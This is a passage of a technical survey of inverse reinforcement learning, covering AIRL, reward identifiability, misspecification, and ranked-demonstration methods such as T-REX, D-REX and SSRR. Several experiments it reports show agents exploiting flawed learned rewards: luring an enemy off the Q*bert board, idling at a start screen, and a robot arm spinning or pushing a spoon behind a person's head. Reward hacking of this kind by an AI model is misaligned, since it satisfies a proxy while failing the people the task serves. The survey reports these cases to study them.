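Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 60% of the time, the learner takes it 20% of the time, and $e^f$ has correctly reached 0.6. The classifier outputs 0.75, and the reward is $\log 0.6 - \log 0.2$, or 1.10. Once the learner also takes the action 60% of the time, the classifier outputs 0.5 and the reward is 0, but $f$ is still $\log 0.6$, so it remains available for reuse.

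Unfortunately, $f$ is the wrong reward to reuse when the environment changes. At this point it is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which equals the advantage of each action, meaning the action's value minus the state's value. The corridor table lists these advantages. Fu and colleagues found that such a reward mostly encourages the learner to mimic the demonstrator's old actions, even where they no longer work.

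### Separating the reward from the shaping

Their solution was to give the shaping a place of its own. They split $f$ into two learned functions,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ depends only on the current state and $h$ can absorb any shaping. When the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form. Training can then match the two term by term, with $g$ equal to the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equal to the value function plus a constant. After training, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

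Besides a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, the proof requires that training reach the best classifier, that the demonstrator follow the maximum entropy model, and that all states in the environment be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The corridor meets this condition because from B the robot can reach A or C or stay at B, and from C it can also reach the room.

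If a robot in a corridor had to move to an adjacent cell at every step, its behaviour would not be enough to identify the reward. Adding 1 to the reward of every second cell and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the others would not affect what it did, because it would alternate between the two kinds of cell whichever way it moved, and the changes would cancel. If the robot were later allowed to stand still, the altered reward would lead it to stop on one of the cells with the extra point.

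Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found the original statement of this condition imprecise about the role of actions. If there is only one action and it leads to random states, all the states may be linked, but watching the demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward. They proved that the condition is exactly right when the dynamics are deterministic, or when each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

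Restricting $g$ to states limits which preferences it can represent. A taxi driver's dislike of hard left turns, for example, is about an action, so $g$ can't represent it unless the state records the turn.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which only state 0 had a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal after the dynamics changed. A version whose reward also depended on the action learned an advantage function instead, and a policy trained on that function did only slightly better than a random one. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, but the dynamics in this test were random, so the method worked somewhat beyond the proof's conditions.

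In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. Much as in the corridor, the rewards that depended on actions led the point along its old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs, then trained a new policy on the frozen reward. These are the average scores over five runs:

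| What was reused | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory method, state-only | −43.4 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −58.8 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. No demonstration contained the new gait, so this is evidence that a reward can transfer where a policy can't. The comparison with GAIL overstates the reward's advantage, though, because the GAIL policy was not trained in the new body, while the AIRL policy had a full round of RL. Training with the AIRL reward also achieved only 41% of the score that the same RL algorithm achieved with the true reward.

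For the continuous tasks, the reward that transferred, $g$, was linear in the state, and only the shaping term $h$ was a neural network. A linear function suits a goal as simple as moving forwards, and it is less likely to overfit to the training environment. Fu and colleagues also trained the classifier on the learner's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds, so that the reward didn't fit only the latest policy.

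AIRL had no advantage over GAIL when the environment was the same in training and test. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a program trained on the true reward.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
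| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

Fu and colleagues report negligible differences in performance between GAIL and the unrestricted version. The state-only version, the one whose reward transfers, scored lower on the ant task and reached only half the demonstrator's score on HalfCheetah.

### Later tests of adversarial IRL

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AIRL with a newer RL algorithm and a neural state-only reward. Their version earned between 0% and 19% of the demonstrator's return on four simulated robots, "even after tremendous tuning". Two other groups had reported similar trouble. These poor results may be partly due to the implementation, since AIRL did much better in later tests by Diwan and colleagues, although the reward it learned there was of little use for training a new policy.

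Ni and colleagues' own method, f-IRL, adjusts a state-only reward until the policy trained on it visits each state about as often as the demonstrator does. New policies trained from scratch on its rewards earned 82% to 102% of the demonstrator's return. On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and a maximum entropy method with a state-only reward scored 145.5. Both are close to AIRL's 130.3, which Ni and colleagues appear to have taken from the original paper. Unlike AIRL, neither method trains its policy to fool a classifier. All three use rewards that ignore actions, which is a likelier reason for the transfer than adversarial training. Zeng and colleagues' state-only reward also transferred to an altered ant, which fits this explanation.

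*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) applied AIRL to a much harder case, two-player limit hold'em poker, using a dataset with over a million recorded decisions. An ordinary RL agent learns the result of a hand only at its end, so a learned reward for each decision could in principle speed up its training. An agent trained on the AIRL reward played a standard agent trained on the actual winnings. Over a million tournaments, the AIRL agent lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Professionals regard a difference of 50 thousandths as meaningful, and a player who folded every hand would lose about 750.

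Silue and colleagues blame the size of the game and the hidden cards. The training set also contained no folds, because players who fold don't show their cards. Their hybrid method adds a behavioural cloning term to the policy's objective and noise to its actions. It can also pull the learned reward towards the true one where that is known. An agent trained on the hybrid reward won 96 thousandths per hand. These rewards depend on actions, so the experiment doesn't test the state-only version, but it does show that a learned reward can be of little use for training even when the rules of the game stay the same.

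### What demonstrations can determine

AIRL's guarantee depends on restricting the reward to states. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains undetermined without that restriction. Let $\lambda$ be the weight that the demonstrator gives to entropy. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

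The policy determines the first term but leaves $v$ free. Counting the rewards and probabilities in the corridor gives the same result. There are three cells with three actions in each, so there are nine rewards. The probabilities in each cell add up to one, so the policy gives only six independent probabilities. This leaves three numbers free, one for each cell.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on the next state as well, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a dry or wet floor with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as +10 for dry and −10 for wet, so a demonstrator who cares about the average behaves identically under both. If the floor is later always wet, the two rewards differ by 10. Rewards for transitions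 that never happen in training are even less constrained. While the door is at C, nobody can step from A into the room, so the data are compatible with any reward for doing so.

As long as the environment stays the same, any of the candidate rewards is enough to find the best policy, because they all lead to the same one. Skalse and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the dynamics change. For any expected reward chosen for each state and action whose outcome has changed, some reward function fits the old demonstrations perfectly and produces exactly those values. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not contradict AIRL's guarantee for state-only rewards. Without a state-only restriction, the algorithm's inductive biases determine what the learned reward assigns after the change.

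### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

These results assume that the demonstrator behaves as the algorithm supposes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far real behaviour can differ from the assumed model, given unlimited data, before the learned reward fails each of two standards. The lenient standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the strict one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

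An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value under the best policy, tolerates much more. It meets the lenient standard whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This includes a driver who takes the best turn 40% of the time and two worse ones 30% each, but not one who usually takes the second-best turn at one junction out of habit. On the strict standard, both the Boltzmann model and the maximum entropy model tolerate only a wrong estimate of how random the demonstrator is.

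None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, because researchers often choose this value somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely check which one a demonstrator used. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. However, in their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors and concluded that very mild misspecification can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

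Fu and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because their demonstrators were programs trained with RL on the true reward, which made the assumption of near-optimal behaviour roughly correct by design. Human demonstrators are not guaranteed to behave near-optimally.

### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn a demonstrator's weaknesses along with their reward. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, where the planner turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Only the resulting policy is observable. For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward, so observing the policy can't rule out any reward.

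A person in the corridor might walk left from B and push at the wall, although the door is at C. She may want to enter the room but misremember where the door is, or she may like standing at A. Armstrong and Mindermann add three stranger explanations that fit any behaviour equally well: she has no goals and acts from fixed habit; she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, each for its own sake; or she hates exactly those actions and always chooses what she likes least.

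Occam's razor, which favours the explanation with the shortest description, does not rule out the three strange pairs. Any planner and reward that together reproduce the policy must contain about as much information as the policy itself, and these three pairs contain hardly any more. A sensible account, with real goals and specific biases, is likely to be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives a pair that is almost as simple as the original and predicts the same actions, but has the opposite goals.

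This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would have this property, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. The simpler result, that for every reward there is some planner that fits, doesn't depend on the choice of language.

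They conclude that IRL needs what they call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. The maximum entropy model makes one by treating departures from the best action as noise, with departures being rarer the more reward they lose. IRL can still be useful in practice, but more data can't correct a bad assumption. This matters for any learner meant to outperform its demonstrator, because the learner has to identify which of the demonstrator's actions to improve on.

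### Several environments, several demonstrators, distributions over rewards

Shaping is easier to deal with than irrationality. Cao and colleagues' formula holds in each environment, with a different value function but the same reward. Subtracting the formula for one environment from the formula for another cancels the reward and leaves equations for the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues' experiment with varied dynamics shows the benefit in practice.

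The "enough" condition is hard to meet. Watching the demonstrator with the door at C and again with the door at A would not determine the corridor's reward, because every move into or out of B has the same result in both layouts. One could still shape the reward around B without changing the behaviour in either. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

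Demonstrators with different degrees of patience can help identify a reward, just as demonstrations in several environments can. The demonstrators must share the same reward, and the algorithm must know each one's discount factor. Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount factor can lead the algorithm to infer the wrong reward. Varied demonstrations also do not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's strange explanations, which can fit behaviour in any number of environments. If all the demonstrators have the same bias, adding more of them makes the bias look more like a preference.

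Another response is to keep several candidate rewards instead of choosing one. Bayesian IRL starts from a prior belief about which rewards are plausible and uses the demonstrations to compute a probability for each. For the corridor, it could keep both the true reward and the shaped one as candidates. If the robot then found that the door had moved, it could notice that the two rewards led to different actions, and ask for help or act cautiously. More demonstrations with the door at C would not change the relative probabilities of the two rewards, which depend entirely on the prior because both rewards explain the behaviour equally well.

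*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward as random, so the same action in the same state can produce different rewards. One example is handling a fragile object, where slight differences in contact change the outcome. Most IRL methods compare only the average returns of the demonstrator and the learner, but this method compares the whole distributions. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. This can capture an aversion to risk that an average would hide. However, it can't detect shaping, because shaping moves both distributions by the same amount when the runs begin in the same state.

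## Outperforming the demonstrator with ranked demonstrations

If a demonstrator's errors are random, a learner can outperform the demonstrator just by optimising the fitted reward, as in the three-route example. Systematic errors, which the demonstrator makes every time, are harder to correct because they become part of the reward.

If a driver has never heard of a new tunnel and takes the ring road every morning, the fitted reward will be higher for the ring road, and optimising it harder only makes the learner take the ring road more reliably. Recording more of the driver's trips doesn't help. A different kind of information might help, such as a passenger's judgement that the one trip through the tunnel was better than the rest.

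Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned rewards from ranked demonstrations in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They wanted a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas ordinary IRL, they argue, looks for one that justifies the demonstrations. Their method, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, though some of those wins are much better evidence than others.

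### Two earlier ways past the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, kept Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum of features but assumed that the designer knows the sign of each weight, that is, which features are good and which are bad. With every feature written so that more of it is better, learning becomes a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst beside the demonstrator:

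$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w\ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1} \; w\cdot(\mu_\pi - \mu_E).$$

Suppose there are two features. The demonstrator averages 0.4 and 0.5 on them, and the learner finds a policy that averages 0.6 and 0.8. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the first feature, and the learner still beats the demonstrator by 0.2. If the signs were unknown, the opponent could give the first feature a weight of −1, and the learner would lose by 0.2. The only safe policy would then be to match the demonstrator exactly, as Abbeel and Ng's method does. Knowing the signs therefore allows a policy substantially better than the demonstrator's, but somebody has to supply both the features and the signs.

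In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) used recordings of a pilot repeatedly flying a model helicopter through aerobatic manoeuvres, never perfectly. Their algorithm assumes that the flights were all attempts at the same trajectory, infers that trajectory, and learns a model of the helicopter's dynamics near it. The autonomous helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case, and it flew some manoeuvres, including loops, that no autonomous helicopter had managed before. This is impressive evidence from real hardware, but it concerns only errors that vary between flights. If the pilot had drifted left on every attempt, the recordings would not have shown that the drift was unintended.

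### Learning a reward from a ranking

T-REX needs neither known signs nor hand-made features, and it doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, only what the demonstrator's states looked like. It has four steps:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A program cuts short clips of equal length from pairs of demonstrations and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better.
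3. A neural network, which outputs a reward for each state, trains to give the better clip the higher total.
4. An RL algorithm optimises a policy on the finished reward.

For the third step, the predicted returns $\hat R$ of a worse clip $i$ and a better clip $j$ define a probability that $j$ is the better one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{e^{\hat R(j)}}{e^{\hat R(i)} + e^{\hat R(j)}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log P(i \prec j).$$

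If the network predicts returns of 3 for the worse clip and 5 for the better one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the predictions are reversed, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The derivative of the loss with respect to the better clip's return is $P - 1$, which is −0.12 in the first case and −0.88 in the second, so training changes the network most where it has the order wrong.

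Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It exponentiates returns like the maximum entropy model, but the sum in its denominator has only two terms. Fitting the reward is therefore an ordinary classification problem that needs no map, sampler or RL. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

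A reward fitted in this way can favour behaviour that is better than any demonstration. Suppose a robot makes three runs of 2, 4 and 6 metres, ranked from worst to best. Matching the average behaviour would mean running 4 metres. A reward of one point per metre reproduces the ranking and also gives 20 points to an undemonstrated run of 20 metres. But if the robot also leaned further forward in the better runs, a reward for leaning would reproduce the ranking just as well, and RL could maximise it by making the robot fall forward. The ranking alone doesn't determine which of these rewards the network learns.

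T-REX compares clips rather than whole demonstrations because twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the clip from the better game as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a good passage. To limit this, they never started the clip from the better game earlier than the clip from the worse one, so the opening of a good game was not compared with the later stages of a poor one. This rule also favours rewards that rise as the game goes on. Finn and colleagues built the same assumption of steady progress into their cost function.

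### Atari scores with true and human rankings

For each game, the demonstrations were 12 full games played by an RL agent at successive stages of its training. Brown and colleagues ranked them by true score but blanked out the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't use them. In a second test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of these demonstrations side by side and chose the better one. Each pair got six judgements, and the most common one became its label. The T-REX scores below are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

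| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

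Given the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration in four games. GAIL, which also received the demonstrator's actions and better training data, beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders. A version of behavioural cloning that works without recorded actions didn't beat the average demonstration in any game.

Brown and colleagues also checked the learned rewards by comparing predicted returns with true scores on play much better than any demonstration. The two corresponded well for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. In Pong, the network gave higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored zero on Hero, where the player must get through a maze, blow up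 walls, rescue people and destroy enemies.

Q\*bert has the largest score in the table but is the weakest evidence, because the learner outperformed the demonstrator without a reward that captured good play. The learned reward extrapolated poorly on this game, but the RL agent found that it could repeatedly score points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

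In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, three of the same researchers (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) later trained an agent without demonstrations, for the same number of frames, on a reward of 1 for every time step. It scored 17,074 on Q\*bert and 5,584 on Beam Rider, well above the best demonstrations, because staying alive in those games brings points. It even beat T-REX on Beam Rider. T-REX's success on these two games may therefore owe little to the ranking. The agent scored only 69 on Breakout, 1 on Seaquest and 0 on Enduro, where a player can do nothing indefinitely. T-REX's scores of 221 on Breakout and 587 on Enduro are therefore much better evidence that a reward learned from a ranking can extrapolate.

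With human labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. On Enduro, only 59% of the labels were right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the score collapsed. In a controlled test on the simulated Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

The T-REX experiments also used demonstrations by human novices, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best human demonstration in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best demonstration in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360), which, like Hero, are maze games with competing objectives.

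### Robots, and using time as the ranking

T-REX was also tested on three simulated robots, scored by distance travelled. With HalfCheetah demonstrations that covered at most 12.5 units, it reached 46.9. With better demonstrations of up to 89.9 units, it reached 143.4, compared with 199.1 for RL on the true reward. The agent trained from the worst demonstrations crawled as the demonstrator did, but faster, and did not learn to run upright, which works better. On Ant, T-REX failed when the best demonstration covered 54.6 units. It travelled only 7.3 units, and the learned reward correlated less well with the true one.

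Brown and colleagues then ranked the demonstrations by the order in which the learning agent had produced them instead of by quality, assuming that later attempts are better. The results were similar in most settings. The score on HalfCheetah even reached 154.7 with the best set of demonstrations, although it varied a lot between runs. In principle, one could therefore learn a reward by watching somebody practise. However, the agent here was an RL program that improved because it was training on the true reward, so the order of its attempts contained a good deal of information about that reward. The order would be less useful if it came from a person who picks up bad habits while practising.

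### Making rankings by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and many existing datasets have no rankings. Brown and colleagues generate rankings automatically with disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX). The method clones a policy from the demonstrations, then runs it with increasing noise. At noise level $\eta$, a random action replaces the policy's choice with probability $\eta$. D-REX ranks the least noisy trajectories highest and passes the ranked trajectories to T-REX.

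Whatever becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, and whatever becomes rarer is probably good. A feature that is equally common at every level probably has no effect on the reward. The ranking is valid if noise reliably makes the policy worse. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best action with probability $\beta$, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. The probability of a wrong action is then

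$$p(\eta) = 1 - \beta(1-\eta).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.6, wrong actions make up 40% of the total without noise, 70% at a noise level of 0.5 and 100% at a noise level of 1. This calculation ignores how errors compound, but measured scores fell fairly steadily with noise in the experiments. The cloned policy must also be clearly better than random play, because otherwise adding noise would not make it clearly worse.

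D-REX made 100 ranked trajectories per task from one demonstration for each robot and ten for each Atari game. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, scoring 973 against 188 on HalfCheetah, 248 against 134 on Enduro and 95 against 59 on Breakout. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 while the demonstrations averaged 3.7. On Hopper, D-REX scored 2,072 with a very large spread, and GAIL did better with 2,700. D-REX's score of 22,544 on Q\*bert again came from a loophole in the game.

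The method still relied on some human knowledge. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues added four recordings in which the player did nothing and ranked them last. Without them, the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and the RL agent sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. This ranking assumes that doing nothing is bad, which is usually true in video games but not in every risky task.

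D-REX is designed for random errors, and its ranking can make systematic errors worse. The cloned driver takes the ring road every morning. Adding noise produces trips that sometimes leave it, and D-REX ranks those trips lower, so the learned reward favours the ring road. A human ranking could correct this habit if at least one demonstration avoided the ring road. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) raises the related objections that a random action can do great harm at a critical moment and none at other times, and that random noise produces only some of the many ways to do a task badly.

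### A condition for beating the demonstrator

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to outperform its demonstrator. Let $J^*$ be the best possible return on the true reward and $J_D$ the average return of the demonstrations. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, which may be the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. It differs from the true reward by $e(s)$ in state $s$. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrations if

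$$J^* - J_D \;>\; \lVert \mu_{\pi^*} - \mu_{\hat\pi}\rVert_\infty + \frac{2\max_s |e(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum. The first term on the right is the largest difference in any feature average between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the learned one, and the second is the largest error in the reward, accumulated over time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 in any state, the second term is 2. If the first term is 1, the guarantee covers a demonstrator who falls 5 points short of the optimum but not one who falls 2 points short. If the largest error is 0.05, the second term rises to 10 and the guarantee covers neither demonstrator.

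It is therefore easier to outperform a poor demonstrator than a good one. The guarantee also fails if the learned reward is badly wrong in a single state, even one that appears in no demonstration. The learner may still outperform the demonstrator when the condition is not met, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

Rankings aren't part of the condition, but Brown and colleagues argue that they reduce the error $e$. Each comparison between two trajectories rules out the weights that would put them in the wrong order. If the comparisons are random and correct, each one removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so ten would remove about 99.9%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that drawing such comparisons at random isn't feasible. D-REX's noisy trajectories are a practical substitute, but they don't have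 the same guarantee.

### Fitting how fast performance falls

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) point out in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that this discards useful information. If there are three noise levels and the predicted returns of the least and most noisy trajectories are fixed, D-REX's loss is smallest when the middle trajectory's predicted return is exactly halfway between them. This holds whether the middle noise level is 50% or 1%, although a policy with 1% noise should do almost as well as one with none.

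To see what actually happens, they added noise to trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve,

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}} + y_0,$$

whose four parameters set its height, steepness and position. These curves fitted the true returns almost perfectly, explaining 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

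The true returns are unknown in a real application, so self-supervised reward regression (SSRR) starts by running adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds varying amounts of noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve to the scores as a function of noise level, which smooths out many of the rough reward's errors. It then trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve's value at its noise level. The rough reward comes from adversarial IRL's classifier, which is reliable only near the current policy, so Chen and colleagues also added noise to the policy during adversarial training and corrected for it with importance weights.

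| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy | Correlation with true reward, D-REX | Correlation with true reward, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The correlations are averages over five learned rewards. For the policy scores, Chen and colleagues picked, for each method, the learned reward that correlated best with the true one. A user without the true reward couldn't make that choice and should probably expect lower scores.

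They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. The learned stroke returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. The ball's downward acceleration, which includes gravity, was 14% greater, and Chen and colleagues put the gain in topspin at 40%. These averages cover only successful strokes. The robot failed in a quarter of its attempts, compared with four out of five for the policy from adversarial IRL.

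Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, instead model the demonstrator as acting well but misjudging the reward. They assume an independent misjudgement at every decision, which gives the familiar formula in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. The misjudgements are therefore not systematic, and they average out just as slips do. The paper derives a condition for beating the demonstrator that, like D-REX's, is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor, but it doesn't require a linear reward.

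### Rewards that latch on to accidental features

The leaning robot above was hypothetical, but the same thing happens in experiments. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) uses three simulated tasks in which a robot arm must reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained rewards with the same loss as T-REX on 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons, far more than most projects could collect. They made the trajectories by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does.

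| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Learned reward of its own policy | Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | Success, own policy | Success, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

All three rewards could rank new trajectories from the same source with high accuracy, but optimising them mostly led to failure. RL had optimised the rewards successfully, since its policies scored higher on them than good policies did. The policies failed because the learned rewards were wrong in places the training data didn't cover.

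In the reaching task, fast-moving arms happened to have slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the RL agent folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Moving the spoon past the mouth makes the signed difference negative, so the agent learned to bring the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

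Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the network had misused the spoon's position, which is a relevant input. Leaving out a relevant input was worse. When the network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, although it couldn't observe the food either.

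When Tien and colleagues trained rewards on labels from a simulated user who sometimes preferred the slightly worse trajectory, test accuracy stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. The agent did even worse when they penalised it for straying from the training data. High accuracy alongside poor policies is strong evidence that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor test of a reward that RL will optimise. It is better to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does.

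RL agents can make a similar mistake even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. With a learned reward, the confusion can arise both when the network fits the reward and when the agent learns from it. Tien and colleagues suggest asking for new comparisons as the policy changes, so that someone can mark the spinning arm as bad.

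### Demonstrators who aim for good enough

Recent work has looked for guarantees that don't depend on a single ranking. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often settle for behaviour they find acceptable instead of seeking the best. For example, a novice may be satisfied with landing a simulated lunar lander slowly and jerkily. The learner then aims to produce behaviour that the demonstrator would also accept, without knowing exactly what the demonstrator requires.

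Their method measures each trajectory by several cost features, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. If the learner has a lower cost than the demonstrator on every feature, the demonstrator should accept the result, however he or she weighs them. For a feature with cost $f$ for the learner and $\tilde f$ for the demonstrator, the shortfall is

$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha(f - \tilde f) + 1\big),$$

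which is zero only if the learner wins by at least $1/\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10, and a demonstration has an offset of 0.3 and a rotation speed of 0.2. A learner with 0.1 and 0.25 has no shortfall on the offset but a shortfall of 1.5 on rotation. RL trains the policy to reduce the total shortfall directly, without learning a reward. A demonstration that the learner already beats by the margin on every feature has no further influence, so training concentrates on the best demonstrations without anyone having ranked them.

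Shah and colleagues report much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than earlier imitation methods, along with competitive true returns. The guarantee requires features for which less is always better, which is the same kind of knowledge that Syed and Schapire needed. Beating the demonstrations on every feature is also hard when the features conflict, since a faster landing, for example, may have to be rougher.

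### Several imperfect demonstrators

A ranking can't express the fact that two demonstrators are equally good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace it with a number for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. If demonstrator $k$ has occupancy measure $\rho_k$ and limit $\epsilon_k$, the rewards that remain possible are those that satisfy

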